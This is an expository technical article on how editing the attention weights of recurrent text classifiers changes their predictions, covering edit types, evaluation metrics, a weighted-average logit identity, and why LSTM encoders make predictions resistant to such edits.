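# How changes to attention weights flip a model's predictions, and how regularisation alters this sensitivity

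## Attention classifiers and the ways their weights can be changed

A text classifier sorts passages into categories, such as film reviews into positive and negative, or hospital discharge notes by whether they record diabetes. Many neural classifiers use attention, which gives each word a non-negative weight, with the weights adding up to one. The classifier bases its decision on the weighted average of the vectors that represent the words. The weights look like a ranking of the words by importance, and researchers have often displayed them as a heat map over the text to explain a prediction.

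In 2019 several groups began to test that habit by changing the attention weights of trained models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that they could often shuffle the weights, or move them to quite different words, and get almost the same prediction. Later work showed that certain changes to training make predictions much easier to flip, though researchers disagree about whether that makes attention a better explanation.

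### The model

Most of the studies use the same small network. Its first layer replaces each of the $T$ words in a text with an embedding, a list of usually 300 numbers from a lookup table.

The next component is the encoder, usually a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network). An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads the text one word at a time and carries a memory from each word to the next. Learned gates control how much of the memory to keep and how much of the new word to add. One LSTM reads from left to right and another from right to left. Joining their outputs at position $t$ gives the hidden state $h_t$, a vector that represents word $t$ in its context and can include information from any other word in the text.

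The attention mechanism then computes an attention score $u_t$ for each hidden state. Two formulas are common, the additive one and the scaled dot product:

$$u_t = v^\top \tanh(W h_t + b) \qquad\text{or}\qquad u_t = \frac{q^\top h_t}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $m$ is the length of a hidden state, and training sets the values of $v$, $W$, $b$ and $q$. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{u_t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{u_j}}$$

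The exponential exaggerates differences. A word whose score is higher by 2 gets about seven times the weight.

The last step averages the hidden states and applies a linear classifier:

$$c = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t, \qquad z = w^\top c + b_0, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $z$ is the logit and $p$ is the probability of the positive class. The predicted class changes at the decision boundary, where $z = 0$ and $p = 0.5$. Because this step is linear, $z$ is a weighted average of word-level scores, one for each hidden state.

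In tasks with two texts, such as a question and a passage, the attention score also depends on a query vector, which comes from the second text. Single-text tasks have no such vector, and Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, leave the query out. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, use a learned query in their dot-product models, the same for every text. With their software's default starting values, training always ended with equal weights on all words, and none of the changes they tried making to the weights affected performance. This apparent robustness was an artefact, because shuffling equal weights does nothing. Larger random starting values fixed the problem.

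Training adjusts all these parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the labels of the training texts. A regulariser is an extra term in the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \delta L_{\text{reg}}$$

Tutek (2022), in *Extending the recurrent neural network model for improved compositional modelling*, describes the purpose of a regulariser as biasing training towards solutions that are simpler or show some desired behaviour. The factor $\delta$ sets how much the regulariser counts relative to performance on the task. A regulariser acts only during training, so it can affect a later change to the attention weights only through the parameters it leaves behind. The regularised model is usually compared with a base model, which lacks this added term but still has a mild regulariser. Jain and Wallace penalised the squared size of all parameters with a factor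 of 0.00001, and Tutek and Šnajder kept a weight decay of the same value.

### Editing the weights of a trained model

An attention edit replaces the attention weights of a trained model and keeps everything else fixed, including the hidden states. The classifier then runs again on the new weighted average of these states. Fragility is the degree to which such edits change the model's predictions.

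The simplest change is uniform weighting, which gives every word the weight $1/T$. Permutation randomly reassigns the learned weights among the words; Jain and Wallace drew 100 permutations for each text and recorded the median change in output. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) also drew new weights at random between 0 and 1 and rescaled them to sum to one. In a long text this should differ little from uniform weighting, since the random highs and lows mostly cancel in the average. Their results on IMDB film reviews fit this expectation, with accuracy falling by 6.3 points with uniform weights and by 6.4 with random ones.

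In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) instead set the weights of chosen hidden states to zero and renormalised the remaining weights by dividing them by their sum. Without renormalising, the average would shrink towards the zero vector in a way that never happened in training, and a changed output might reflect only that shrinkage. Their main models differ a little from the network above because they have five or ten output classes, and many apply attention twice, first to the words of each sentence and then to the sentences. Serrano and Smith edited only the final attention layer.

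Jain and Wallace also ran an adversarial search which, unlike the other edits, aims to change the weights substantially without changing the prediction. For each text, an optimiser looks for weights as far as possible from the original ones while keeping the change in output within 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering. A failed search is a sign that the prediction is fragile.

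The search sets every weight freely and separately for each text, whereas in the model one scoring function produces the weights for all texts. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this detaches the weights from the parameters that compute them. They trained a complete second model to match the first model's outputs while attending to different words. The second model has its own encoder and hidden states, so its success or failure does not measure fragility in the sense used above.

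*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) considers a more specialised change, replacing the attention weights with log-odds scores from a logistic regression, a simple linear model.

The effect of a change also depends on when it is made. Vashishth and colleagues compared imposing uniform weights on a trained model with using them from the start of training. On the IMDB reviews, the late change lowered accuracy by 6.3 points and the early one by 0.8, because a model that trains with uniform weights adapts its other parameters to them. Only the late change is an attention edit. Wiegreffe and Pinter's baseline used uniform weights from the start of training. Its F1 score (defined below) on IMDB was 0.879, against 0.902 for learned attention. This comparison indicates how much the task needs learned attention, but not how much a trained model depends on it.

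### Measuring the effect

Tutek and Šnajder report the drop in F1. The F1 score combines precision (the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct) with recall (the share of truly positive texts that the model labels positive):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}, \qquad \Delta F_1 = F_1^{\text{trained}} - F_1^{\text{edited}}$$

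The drop in F1 does not measure how many predictions flipped. A flip that corrects a mistake raises F1, and F1 can collapse even when most predictions stay the same. On hospital notes labelled for diabetes, every edit that Tutek and Šnajder tried reduced F1 to zero, and they left the dataset out of their results. About 80% of the test notes in Jain and Wallace's version of that dataset are negative, so a model that always answers "no diabetes" would be right on most of them but have an F1 of zero.

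F1 also misses any change that stops short of the decision boundary. For this reason Tutek added the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the predicted probability $p_i$ and the true label $y_i$ (0 or 1) over $N$ texts:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Suppose an edit pulls the probability for a truly positive text from 0.95 down to 0.55. The predicted class stays the same, so F1 does not move, but the squared error rises from 0.0025 to 0.2025. The effect of an edit is the edited model's score minus the trained model's, so a fragile model shows a large increase. (Tutek's printed formula subtracts the other way round, although the text describes an increase.)

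Total variation distance compares two sets of probabilities directly, with no reference to the true label:

$$\text{TVD}(y, y') = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}|y_k - y'_k|$$

With two classes, this is the absolute change in $p$. The change needed to flip a prediction depends on its starting value, so a shift of 0.2 can flip a prediction of 0.6 but not one of 0.95. The same formula, applied to the attention weights before and after an edit, gives the mass moved, which is the total attention the edit moves from some words to others.

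For attention weights, however, most of these studies report the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It compares each set of weights with the midpoint between them, $\bar\alpha = (\alpha + \alpha')/2$:

$$\text{JSD}(\alpha,\alpha') = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t \alpha_t \ln\frac{\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_t \alpha'_t \ln\frac{\alpha'_t}{\bar\alpha_t}$$

It is zero when the two sets of weights are identical and reaches its maximum, $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, when no word has weight in both sets. Serrano and Smith apply the same divergence to the model's *outputs*, so their figures are not comparable with Jain and Wallace's. The two measures have the following values for a made-up text of three words with weights 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10.

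| Edit | New weights | Mass moved | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| One possible permutation | 0.10, 0.70, 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Zero the top word and renormalise | 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.34 |

These edits fall in the same order in both columns, but the scales differ. Zeroing the top word's weight moves 70% of the attention but gives only about half the maximum JSD.

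The remaining measure is the share of hidden states one must remove before the decision flips. Serrano and Smith rank the states, zero them from the top down, renormalise each time, and stop at the first flip. A small share means a fragile prediction. The result depends on the ranking, and they compare four: attention weight, random order, gradient (how strongly the output responds to a small change in each weight), and the product of gradient and weight. Mohankumar and colleagues report the share for the attention and random rankings. The measure counts states, not attention, so removing one word out of 200 may move almost all the attention weight or almost none. Serrano and Smith also exclude texts whose decision never changes, even after they have removed every state and given the classifier a vector of zeros, so the published shares leave out some of the most resistant cases.

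### Fragility, unstable attention and sensitivity to the input

The literature uses words like "fragile", "unstable" and "robust" for several different things. Fragility, as defined above, concerns whether changing the attention weights changes the prediction when the text and the model are fixed.

Attention weights can also vary between training runs. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting values of the parameters, and compared their attention on the same texts. The weights were very similar on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of short film-review sentences, but varied widely on the negative diabetes notes. Weights can be this unstable even when fragility is very low, because if the output barely depends on where the attention falls, training does little to favour one set of weights over another.

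Changing the text can also change a prediction. *SEAT* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a sentiment classifier that labels "This film is just plain horrible" negative with 99.9% confidence. Replacing "film" with "movie" and "horrible" with "terrible" made the same classifier label the sentence positive, with 59.2% confidence. The attention weights hardly changed, with a divergence of 0.012 between the two sets out of a maximum of 0.69. Editing the attention weights would not have revealed this weakness, because the flip probably came mostly from the new words' embeddings and hidden states.

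Hu and colleagues treat all of these as one problem of stability. Their formal definition limits fragility, meaning how far the output may move when someone adds noise to the attention weights. They take this to imply robustness to random seeds and altered inputs as well, but that is a hypothesis and does not follow from the definitions.

### What could change the weights in practice

In nearly all of this research, the researchers' own code changes the attention weights. Jain and Wallace present their edits as "what-if" scenarios to test whether the prediction would have been different if the model had attended to other words. Serrano and Smith intervene at the attention layer to separate its effect from that of the encoder before it.

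Ordinary computation also changes attention weights slightly. Rounding a weight to a 16-bit number typically shifts it by less than 0.05% of its value, so the total attention moved across a text stays below a thousandth. That could flip only a prediction that was already very close to the decision boundary. Cruder approximations change the weights more. For example, some software saves time by keeping only the largest weights, which amounts to a zero-and-renormalise edit of the smallest ones. A hardware fault could have an even larger effect, because one corrupted bit can make an attention score enormous, and the softmax would then put almost all the attention on a single word. These are inferences from the arithmetic, and the studies above do not measure how often such changes occur.

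Someone who can only write the input has less control than is needed to edit attention weights directly. Adding or replacing words may well draw attention away from the rest of the text, but in a bidirectional encoder it also changes the other hidden states, so the result counts as sensitivity to the input. Someone who could overwrite the attention weights inside a running model could presumably overwrite its output directly. Tutek and Šnajder warn that their regularised models are more susceptible to attacks that modify the attention weights, but their experiments use uniform weights, permutations and a trained adversary to study interpretability, and do not model an attacker with access to the system.

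## The prediction as a weighted average of word-level scores

The logit is a weighted average of word-level scores, so simple arithmetic gives the effect of any change to the attention weights. Tutek and Šnajder used this to explain why some of their models were fragile.

### Deriving the identity

The logit is $z = w^\top c + b_0$, where $c$ is the weighted average of the hidden states. Because the classifier is linear, $w$ can move inside the sum. The bias $b_0$ can move inside as well, because the weights sum to one and so $b_0 = \sum_t \alpha_t b_0$:

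$$z = w^\top \sum_{t} \alpha_t h_t + b_0 = \sum_{t} \alpha_t \,(w^\top h_t + b_0) = \sum_{t} \alpha_t s_t$$

The word-level score $s_t = w^\top h_t + b_0$ is the logit that the classifier would output if all the attention were on word $t$. It depends on the hidden state $h_t$, which includes context, so the same word can have different scores in different texts. Editing the attention changes the weights $\alpha_t$ but not the scores, so anyone who knows the scores can calculate the result of an edit without rerunning the network.

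Take a made-up text of ten words in which one word scores +4 and the other nine score −0.5. If the strong word has an attention weight of 0.3, the logit is

$$z = 0.3 \times 4 + 0.7 \times (-0.5) = 0.85,$$

which gives a probability of 0.70 for the positive class.

Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, give the same identity for a classifier without a bias and call the terms polarity scores. Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, also use it, and their version shows that the model averages logits before applying the sigmoid. The order can change the predicted class. If the strong word's weight were 0.2, the logit would be 0.4 and the probability 0.60. Averaging the ten words' probabilities (0.98 for the strong word and 0.38 for each of the others) with the same weights would give 0.498, which is the other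 class. The sigmoid compresses high scores, so an average of probabilities understates how much one word with a very high score can outweigh the rest.

With more than two classes, as in Serrano and Smith's models, each class has its own logit and its own set of word-level scores. The prediction flips when another class's logit exceeds that of the predicted class. The gap between two logits is again a weighted average, so the results below apply to each pair of classes. The identity also holds for a single layer with several attention heads, each with its own weights. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) analyses a classifier that averages the outputs of $K$ such heads. Editing one head's weights can move the logit by at most $1/K$ of the range of that head's scores.

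The identity fails if the weights do not sum to one. Suppose an edit sets some weights to zero and leaves the others alone, so that the new weights $\alpha'_t$ sum to $B < 1$. The logit becomes

$$z' = \sum_t \alpha'_t s_t + (1-B)\, b_0 .$$

Zeroing a weight without renormalising has the same effect as putting the missing attention on an extra word whose score is the bias. In the ten-word text, zeroing the strong word this way gives $-0.35 + 0.3\,b_0$. With a bias of 2 this is +0.25, a positive prediction, although all nine remaining words score −0.5. Renormalising gives −0.5 whatever the bias. This is a further reason to renormalise, as Serrano and Smith do. Recent work such as *CVTA* (2026), a study of time-series forecasting, also renormalises.

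### How far an edit can move the logit

A weighted average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers it averages, so no change to the attention weights can push the logit above the highest word-level score or below the lowest. If all the scores are on the same side of the decision boundary, no such change can flip the prediction.

If every word in a text instead scores between 1.8 and 2.2, the probability stays between 0.86 and 0.90 whether the weights are uniform, permuted or chosen by an adversary. The confidence of the original prediction does not show how far different weights could move it. Ten words that each score 0.85 give the same probability of 0.70 as the first example, but no change to the weights alters it.

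When there are scores on both sides of the boundary, the question is how much attention must move. Suppose an edit takes a total mass $m$ from some words and gives it to others. The logit changes by $m$ times the difference between the average score of the words that gain attention and the average score of the words that lose it. This difference is at most the gap between the highest and lowest scores, so

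$$|z' - z| \le m\,(s_{\max} - s_{\min}).$$

The inequality is a standard one, and *Partially ordered models* (2010) includes a short proof of a general version. A flip has to carry the logit at least as far as zero, which gives a minimum for the mass moved:

$$m \ge \frac{|z|}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

In the ten-word text the gap is 4.5, and the decision changes when the strong word's weight falls below one ninth. With a weight of 0.3 on the strong word, the logit is 0.85, and an edit must move at least 0.19 of the attention to change the decision. With a weight of 0.8, the logit is 3.1 (probability 0.96), and the minimum rises to 0.69. Concentrated attention therefore protects a prediction against small edits, but not against uniform weighting, which assigns the same weights whatever the original attention was. The next table shows several edits, assuming that the nine weak words share the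 remaining weight equally.

| Edit | Logit if the strong word had 0.3 | Logit if it had 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 3.10 |
| Uniform weights | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Permutation (nine cases in ten) | −0.15 | −0.40 |
| Zero the strong word and renormalise | −0.50 | −0.50 |

In the tenth case, the permutation returns the largest weight to the strong word, and the logit does not change. The average logit over all possible permutations is −0.05, the same as under uniform weights. These two values are equal for any text because each word's average weight over all permutations is $1/T$. The logits from individual permutations vary around the average logit, and they vary more when the original attention was more concentrated. A permutation can therefore flip a prediction that uniform weights would not flip.

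The formula gives a lower bound, and the attention mass actually needed can be much larger. Flipping a positive prediction with the least movement means shifting attention from the highest-scoring word to the lowest-scoring word, then from the next highest once the first has none left. Suppose that four of the nine weak words scored +1 instead and together held 0.8 of the attention, while the strong word held 0.1 and the other five weak words shared 0.1. The logit would be 1.15, and the formula would give a lower bound of 0.26. But the strong word has only 0.1 to give up, and shifting attention from the +1 words lowers the logit only a third as fast, so the true minimum is 0.57.

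Edits could make a prediction more confident by moving attention from weak words to strong ones. Random edits will usually do the opposite if the trained attention already favours the strong words, and there is some evidence that it does. Snell and colleagues ranked the words in each text by how strongly their scores supported the correct label, then checked how often the most attended word was in the top 5%. On IMDB film reviews it was in 60% of cases, against 5% by chance. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) the figure was 25%, against 8% by chance. Their explanation is that a model first learns which words go with which label, while its attention is still close to uniform. Attention then shifts towards the words that support the right answer, because giving them more weight reduces the loss.

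Even when a prediction is fragile, some attention can be moved without changing the output. In the ten-word text, the nine weak words all have the same score, so moving weight among them does not affect the logit. With 0.3 on the strong word, an adversary could put the other 0.7 on a single weak word. That would move 0.62 of the total attention and produce a very different heat map with exactly the same output. With 0.8 on the strong word, the same change would move only 0.18. A failed adversarial search is therefore a sign of fragility, but a successful one does not rule it out, because the prediction can still flip under uniform weights.

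### Lower confidence without a flip

Tutek and Šnajder attribute the fragility of their regularised models to how few hidden states lie far enough from the decision boundary to support an equally confident prediction. This explains why changing the attention weights makes the model less confident, but the prediction can flip only if some words also lie on the wrong side of the boundary.

If the nine weak words in the example scored exactly 0 instead of −0.5, a weight of 0.3 on the strong word would give a logit of 1.2 and a probability of 0.77. Uniform weights would reduce the logit to 0.4 and the probability to 0.60. This loss of confidence changes the Brier score but not F1. Even removing all attention from the strong word would bring the logit only to the decision boundary, not past it.

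Some texts, such as a positive review that complains about the ending, contain words that favour the other class. In other texts, the prediction can flip only if the neutral words slightly favour that class.

Theoretical work on simpler models suggests that neutral words end up close to the boundary. Sun and Lu analyse a classifier that applies attention directly to the word embeddings, with no encoder. If the dataset is balanced and the attention formula has a suitable scaling factor, training raises the scores of words found only in positive texts, lowers the scores of words found only in negative ones, and hardly changes the scores of words that occur evenly in both. Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025) prove in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* that, in a similar model, a single training step moves each word's embedding along the classifier's weight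 vector by an amount proportional to how much more often the word occurs in positive texts than in negative ones.

Neither model's classifier has a bias, but Tutek and Šnajder's does. A hidden state that carries no information about the class ($w^\top h_t = 0$) then has a score of exactly $b_0$, so the bias shifts all such words by the same amount in every text. A recurrent encoder could add a further common shift. Training may do little to remove this offset when attention is concentrated. With 0.8 of the attention on the strong word, lowering the nine neutral scores from 0 to −0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.1. In Wu and colleagues' model, where each text has exactly one relevant word, the vector that produces the attention scores grows without limit in the later stage of training. Attention therefore becomes increasingly concentrated, which in a model with a bias would make the offset matter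 less to the loss. An edit that spreads the attention out again would restore the offset's full effect.

### Why longer texts are easier to flip

If $k$ of the $T$ words in a text are confident, with an average score of $s$, and the other words have an average score of $o$, the logit under uniform weights is

$$z_{\text{uniform}} = \frac{k}{T}\,s + \left(1 - \frac{k}{T}\right) o .$$

Under uniform weights, the $k$ confident words in a text of $T$ words contribute only the fraction $k/T$ of the average, and this fraction shrinks as texts get longer unless $k$ grows in proportion. Tutek uses this to explain why the two datasets with the shortest texts were the least fragile.

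With the scores from the ten-word example, $s = 4$ and $o = -0.5$, the prediction stays positive only if more than one word in nine is strong, so a single strong word is enough in a text of eight words but not in one of ten. The table applies the same made-up scores to the average text lengths that Tutek and Šnajder list for their datasets.

| Dataset | Average length in words | Weight of one word under uniform attention | Confident words needed |
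|---|---|---|---|
| SST sentences | 17 | 5.9% | 2 |
| AG News articles | 31 | 3.2% | 4 |
| 20 Newsgroups posts | 164 | 0.6% | 19 |
| IMDB reviews | 234 | 0.4% | 27 |
| Diabetes notes | 1,700 | 0.06% | 189 |
| Anaemia notes | 1,927 | 0.05% | 215 |

Learned attention does not have this problem, because the softmax can compensate for length. If all the other words have equal attention scores, a word in a ten-word text needs a score 1.35 higher than theirs to get a weight of 0.3. In a text of 1,927 words, its score must be 6.7 higher. A network can learn a difference that large, so a model can classify long notes well from a handful of words and still fail when its attention weights are replaced with uniform ones.

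Tutek and Šnajder report that the datasets with longer texts were indeed more fragile. With only six datasets, which also differ in subject and number of training examples, it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to length. Length should matter little if the encoder gives nearly every word a confident score, since $k/T$ then stays close to one at any length.

### How F1 can fall to zero while the ranking survives

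A shared offset in the neutral words' scores can make the model assign every text to the same class. This argument rests on the weighted-average identity and invented scores, not on experimental results.

The ten-word text can serve as a typical positive example. In a typical negative example, the strong word scores −4 and the other nine words again score −0.5. With a weight of 0.3 on the strong word, the logits are 0.85 and −1.55, and the model labels both texts correctly. Uniform weights change the logits to −0.05 and −0.85. If the whole dataset consisted of texts like these, the edited model would label every text negative and find no true positives, so F1 would drop from 1 to 0.

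The edited model would still score every positive text above every negative one, so moving the cut-off from 0 to −0.45 would restore all the correct labels. The area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, would remain at its maximum of 1. The Brier score would worsen less severely than F1, rising from 0.06 to 0.18 when the two kinds of text are equally common. Always answering 0.5 would give 0.25. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) notes, in a different setting, that the same ranking can give drastically different classification performance with different cut-offs.

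The direction of the offset also affects F1. If the neutral words scored +0.5, uniform weights would classify every text as positive. Recall would be 1 and precision 0.5, giving an F1 of 0.67 even though just as many predictions would be wrong. F1 doesn't count true negatives, so it depends on which class is treated as positive. In an example from *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), swapping the two labels raised F1 from 0.73 to 0.98 without changing any predictions.

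In long texts the offset can be tiny. Suppose a review has 234 words, of which five score +4 and the rest are nearly neutral. Uniform weights flip the prediction if the nearly neutral words each score below −0.087, a probability of 0.478. On a plot of word-level probabilities, these words would appear to be on the boundary.

The offset probably results from the task itself in some cases. A hospital note that never mentions diabetes consists almost entirely of words that are neutral for the task, and the model has to label it negative. Its logit is an average of those words' scores, so at least the words that get most of the attention must have negative scores. If ordinary words in the positive notes have similar scores, any edit that reduces the attention on the few words that indicate diabetes pushes the prediction towards "no diabetes". This fits Tutek and Šnajder's explanation that F1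 is zero after every edit on the diabetes dataset because very few words reliably indicate the positive class.

An offset would also explain one of their anaemia results. Uniform weights reduced a regularised model's F1 from 91.0 to zero, while permuted weights reduced it to 31.3. Permutation scatters the logits around their value under uniform weights, so some positive notes would land back on the correct side of the decision threshold.

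A real loss of information could also produce an F1 of zero. In a note of 1,700 words, one word that scores 4.5 above the others raises the uniform average by less than 0.003. If the neutral scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, their average varies by about 0.007 from note to note, which is enough to hide the effect of one such word. The effect of ten would be clearly visible. Computing ROC-AUC for the edited models would show whether they still rank positive notes above negative ones.

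## Why ordinary recurrent classifiers resist attention edits

On most datasets, the base model keeps most of its predictions when researchers edit its attention weights. The hospital notes, where one edit can reduce a model's F1 to zero, are unusual. The base model's word-level scores must therefore usually be closer together than those in the ten-word example, or lie further to one side of the decision boundary. The evidence suggests that this is mainly due to the encoder, which lets one informative word change the hidden states of many others.

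### Jain and Wallace's experiments

Jain and Wallace trained models on seven single-text datasets and several that pair two texts. The scores below are for the LSTM models, with F1 in the first seven rows and accuracy in the rest.

| Dataset | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SST | Is a sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 0.81 |
| IMDB | Is a film review positive or negative? | 0.88 |
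| ADR Tweets | Does a tweet mention an adverse drug reaction? | 0.61 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Is a post about baseball or hockey? | 0.94 |
| AG News | Is an article world news or business news? | 0.96 |
| Diabetes | Does a discharge note carry the code for diabetes? | 0.79 |
| Anaemia | Is a patient's anaemia acute or chronic? | 0.92 |
| CNN | Which name from a news article fills the gap in a statement? | 0.64 |
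| bAbI 1, 2, 3 | What is the answer to a question about a short story, given one, two or three relevant sentences? | 1.0, 0.48, 0.62 |
| SNLI | Does one sentence entail another, contradict it, or neither? | 0.78 |

The permutation test shuffles each text's attention weights repeatedly and compares the median change in output with the text's largest original weight. If the word with the largest weight were responsible for the prediction, shuffling should change the output most in texts where that weight was large. In many such texts, the output hardly changed.

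One example is an IMDB review by someone who had thought about walking out of the cinema. The model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive and attended heavily to "waste". Permuting the attention weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. The adversarial search found weights that favoured "was" over "waste" and left the output at 0.01.

A change of 0.006 in the prediction can reflect a much larger change in the logit, because the sigmoid flattens out near 0 and 1. Going from 0.01 to 0.016 raises the logit by about 0.5. The decision boundary is 4.6 away from the starting logit, so the prediction is still far from flipping, but the word-level scores may differ. The flattening also makes the adversarial search, which has a tolerance of 0.01, much more permissive with confident predictions. For a prediction of 0.5, the tolerance permits a logit change of only 0.04, while for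 a prediction of 0.01, the logit can rise by 0.7 or fall without limit.

The search often moved the weights to almost entirely different words, bringing the divergence close to its maximum. Concentrated attention made this only slightly harder. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that the task is easy, because an average IMDB review offers 179 weights to adjust and only one output to hold steady. The permutation results are better evidence of resistance, since random shuffling isn't designed to preserve the prediction.

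The main exception was the positive class of the Diabetes dataset. Permuting the attention weights changed those predictions a lot, and the adversarial search could not move the attention far without changing the output. Jain and Wallace attribute this to the few words that reliably indicate diabetes. Negative notes behaved like most other texts. They contain no such words, so the model reaches the same answer wherever the attention falls.

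### Removing hidden states

Serrano and Smith found similar resistance with a different edit and more classes. Their models classified Yahoo Answers posts into ten topics and predicted star ratings for IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. In their hierarchical recurrent models, the final attention layer usually covers ten sentences or fewer, but zeroing the most heavily weighted sentence and renormalising the remaining weights flipped only about 9% to 14% of decisions, depending on the dataset.

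They also tested "flat" models, which apply attention once, to all the words of a document. They removed hidden states one after another until the decision changed. The flip often came very late, even though only a few attention weights in a long document are large and most are tiny. In several tests, the median share of states removed was at or near 100%. Renormalising gives the remaining states all the attention, so a late flip means that states with almost no original weight would support the same decision by themselves.

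Redundancy in the texts could be part of the reason. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it. Wiegreffe and Pinter's results suggest that redundancy is common in some standard datasets. Their models with uniform attention weights throughout training reached an F1 of 0.960 on AG News and 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups, compared with 0.964 and 0.942 with learned attention. They concluded that these two datasets are poor tests of attention because the models do not need it.

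Redundancy in the texts would protect any model, but Serrano and Smith found large differences between encoders on the same data. When they replaced the recurrent encoder with a convolutional one, in which each hidden state depends only on a word and the two words on each side of it, they could flip decisions by removing a much smaller share of the states. With no encoder, the share fell further. On Amazon reviews, at most 12.4% of the texts required removing more than half the states under any of the four rankings.

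The accuracy of the flat models differed much less. On Yahoo Answers it was 75.5% with the recurrent encoder, 73.1% with the convolutional one and 72.3% with none. Serrano and Smith infer that the recurrent encoder spreads the signal from a few informative words across the hidden states of many others. However, removing states in random order also flipped the decisions of the models without encoders sooner, which suggests that those decisions were already closer to the decision boundary. The comparison is still the best evidence that the encoder, and not only the text, causes the resistance.

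### How a recurrent encoder spreads the signal

Tutek attributes the resistance to two faults in how information moves through a recurrent network. Lateral information leakage occurs when information from neighbouring hidden states overwhelms information from the word itself. Vertical information blockage occurs when the gates erase the word's information before it reaches the hidden state.

Both can arise from the way an LSTM updates its memory. Writing $k_t$ for the memory after word $t$ and $\tilde{k}_t$ for the new content computed at that word, the update is

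$$k_t = f_t \odot k_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{k}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(k_t).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The gates contain numbers between 0 and 1. $f_t$ scales the old memory, $i_t$ the new content and $o_t$ the output. If $i_t$ is near 0 and $f_t$ is near 1, the current word barely changes the memory (blockage) and the old content carries over (leakage).

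Suppose the word "terrible" sets one entry of the memory to 2, and the network then keeps 98% of this entry at each step and adds nothing to it. Ten words later the entry is 1.63. The tanh turns 2 into 0.96 and 1.63 into 0.93, so the two hidden states carry almost the same signal. The left-to-right LSTM carries this signal to the words after "terrible", and the right-to-left LSTM can carry it to the words before, so every hidden state in a 17-word sentence can contain it. After a hundred words the tanh value has dropped to 0.26, and after a thousand it is practically zero. A network can learn to keep more than 98%, but these figures suggest one reason why long hospital notes get less protection than short sentences.

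Nothing in the training objective discourages this. For a text with label $y$, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to a hidden state is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t} = (p - y)\,\alpha_t\, w.$$

In a positive text, $p - y$ is negative, so a training step tends to move every hidden state along the classifier's weight vector $w$, in proportion to its attention weight. This happens whether the word at that position is "superb" or "the".

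In a model without an encoder, these pushes mostly cancel for neutral words. "The" has the same vector in every text, and positive and negative texts push that vector in opposite directions, which is why neutral words lie near the boundary in theoretical work on such models. An encoder removes this cancellation because the hidden state for "the" can differ between positive and negative reviews, so training can give the two states opposite scores. The pushes are probably strongest early in training, while attention is still close to uniform and every position gets a share of the gradient.

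Suppose leakage raises the nine weak words in the ten-word text from −0.5 to +2 and leaves the strong word at +4. With a weight of 0.3 on the strong word, the logit is 2.6 and the probability is 0.93. Uniform weights lower the probability only to 0.90, and removing the strong word lowers it to 0.88. No edit to the attention weights can flip the prediction, even though the nine words by themselves are not evidence for either class.

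Leakage of signal from other words contributes more to this resistance than blockage of a word's own information. If the gates erased a neutral word and put nothing in its place, its hidden state would have a score near the bias and would offer no protection. A hidden state can also keep full information about its word and still carry signal from elsewhere, because the classifier uses only one direction of a space with many dimensions. Tutek and Šnajder support this with an experiment that joined each word's embedding to its hidden state, restoring everything the gates might have erased. On SST, uniform weights then reduced F1 by 1.9 points, compared with 2.8 for the base model with the same attention formula.

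### Signs of leakage in trained models

Tutek measures leakage by how little the F1 and Brier scores change when he edits the attention. This is a measure of resistance, so it cannot show that leakage causes resistance. Evidence for that has to come from the hidden states.

The word-level scores are the most direct evidence. Tutek and Šnajder plotted the base model's scores for each word of an SST sentence as probabilities. Most words, including neutral ones, gave nearly the same probability as the full sentence. They also averaged these probabilities over each dataset. The table shows the base model's averages next to the F1 points it lost under uniform weights, with additive attention first and dot-product attention second.

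| Dataset | Average word-level probability | F1 points lost |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.89, 0.86 | 2.3, 2.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.81, 0.69 | 9.8, 35.2 |
| SST | 0.71, 0.69 | 2.8, 2.6 |
| IMDB | 0.63, 0.59 | 10.0, 18.6 |
| Anaemia | 0.57, 0.54 | 21.6, 10.2 |

Models with higher averages generally lost less. This follows almost from arithmetic, because the logit under uniform weights is the plain average of the word-level scores. The table also shows how much resistance varies. On AG News, an average word is nearly as decisive as a whole article. On 20 Newsgroups, the dot-product base model lost over a third of its F1, so the tendency of ordinary models to resist edits has large exceptions.

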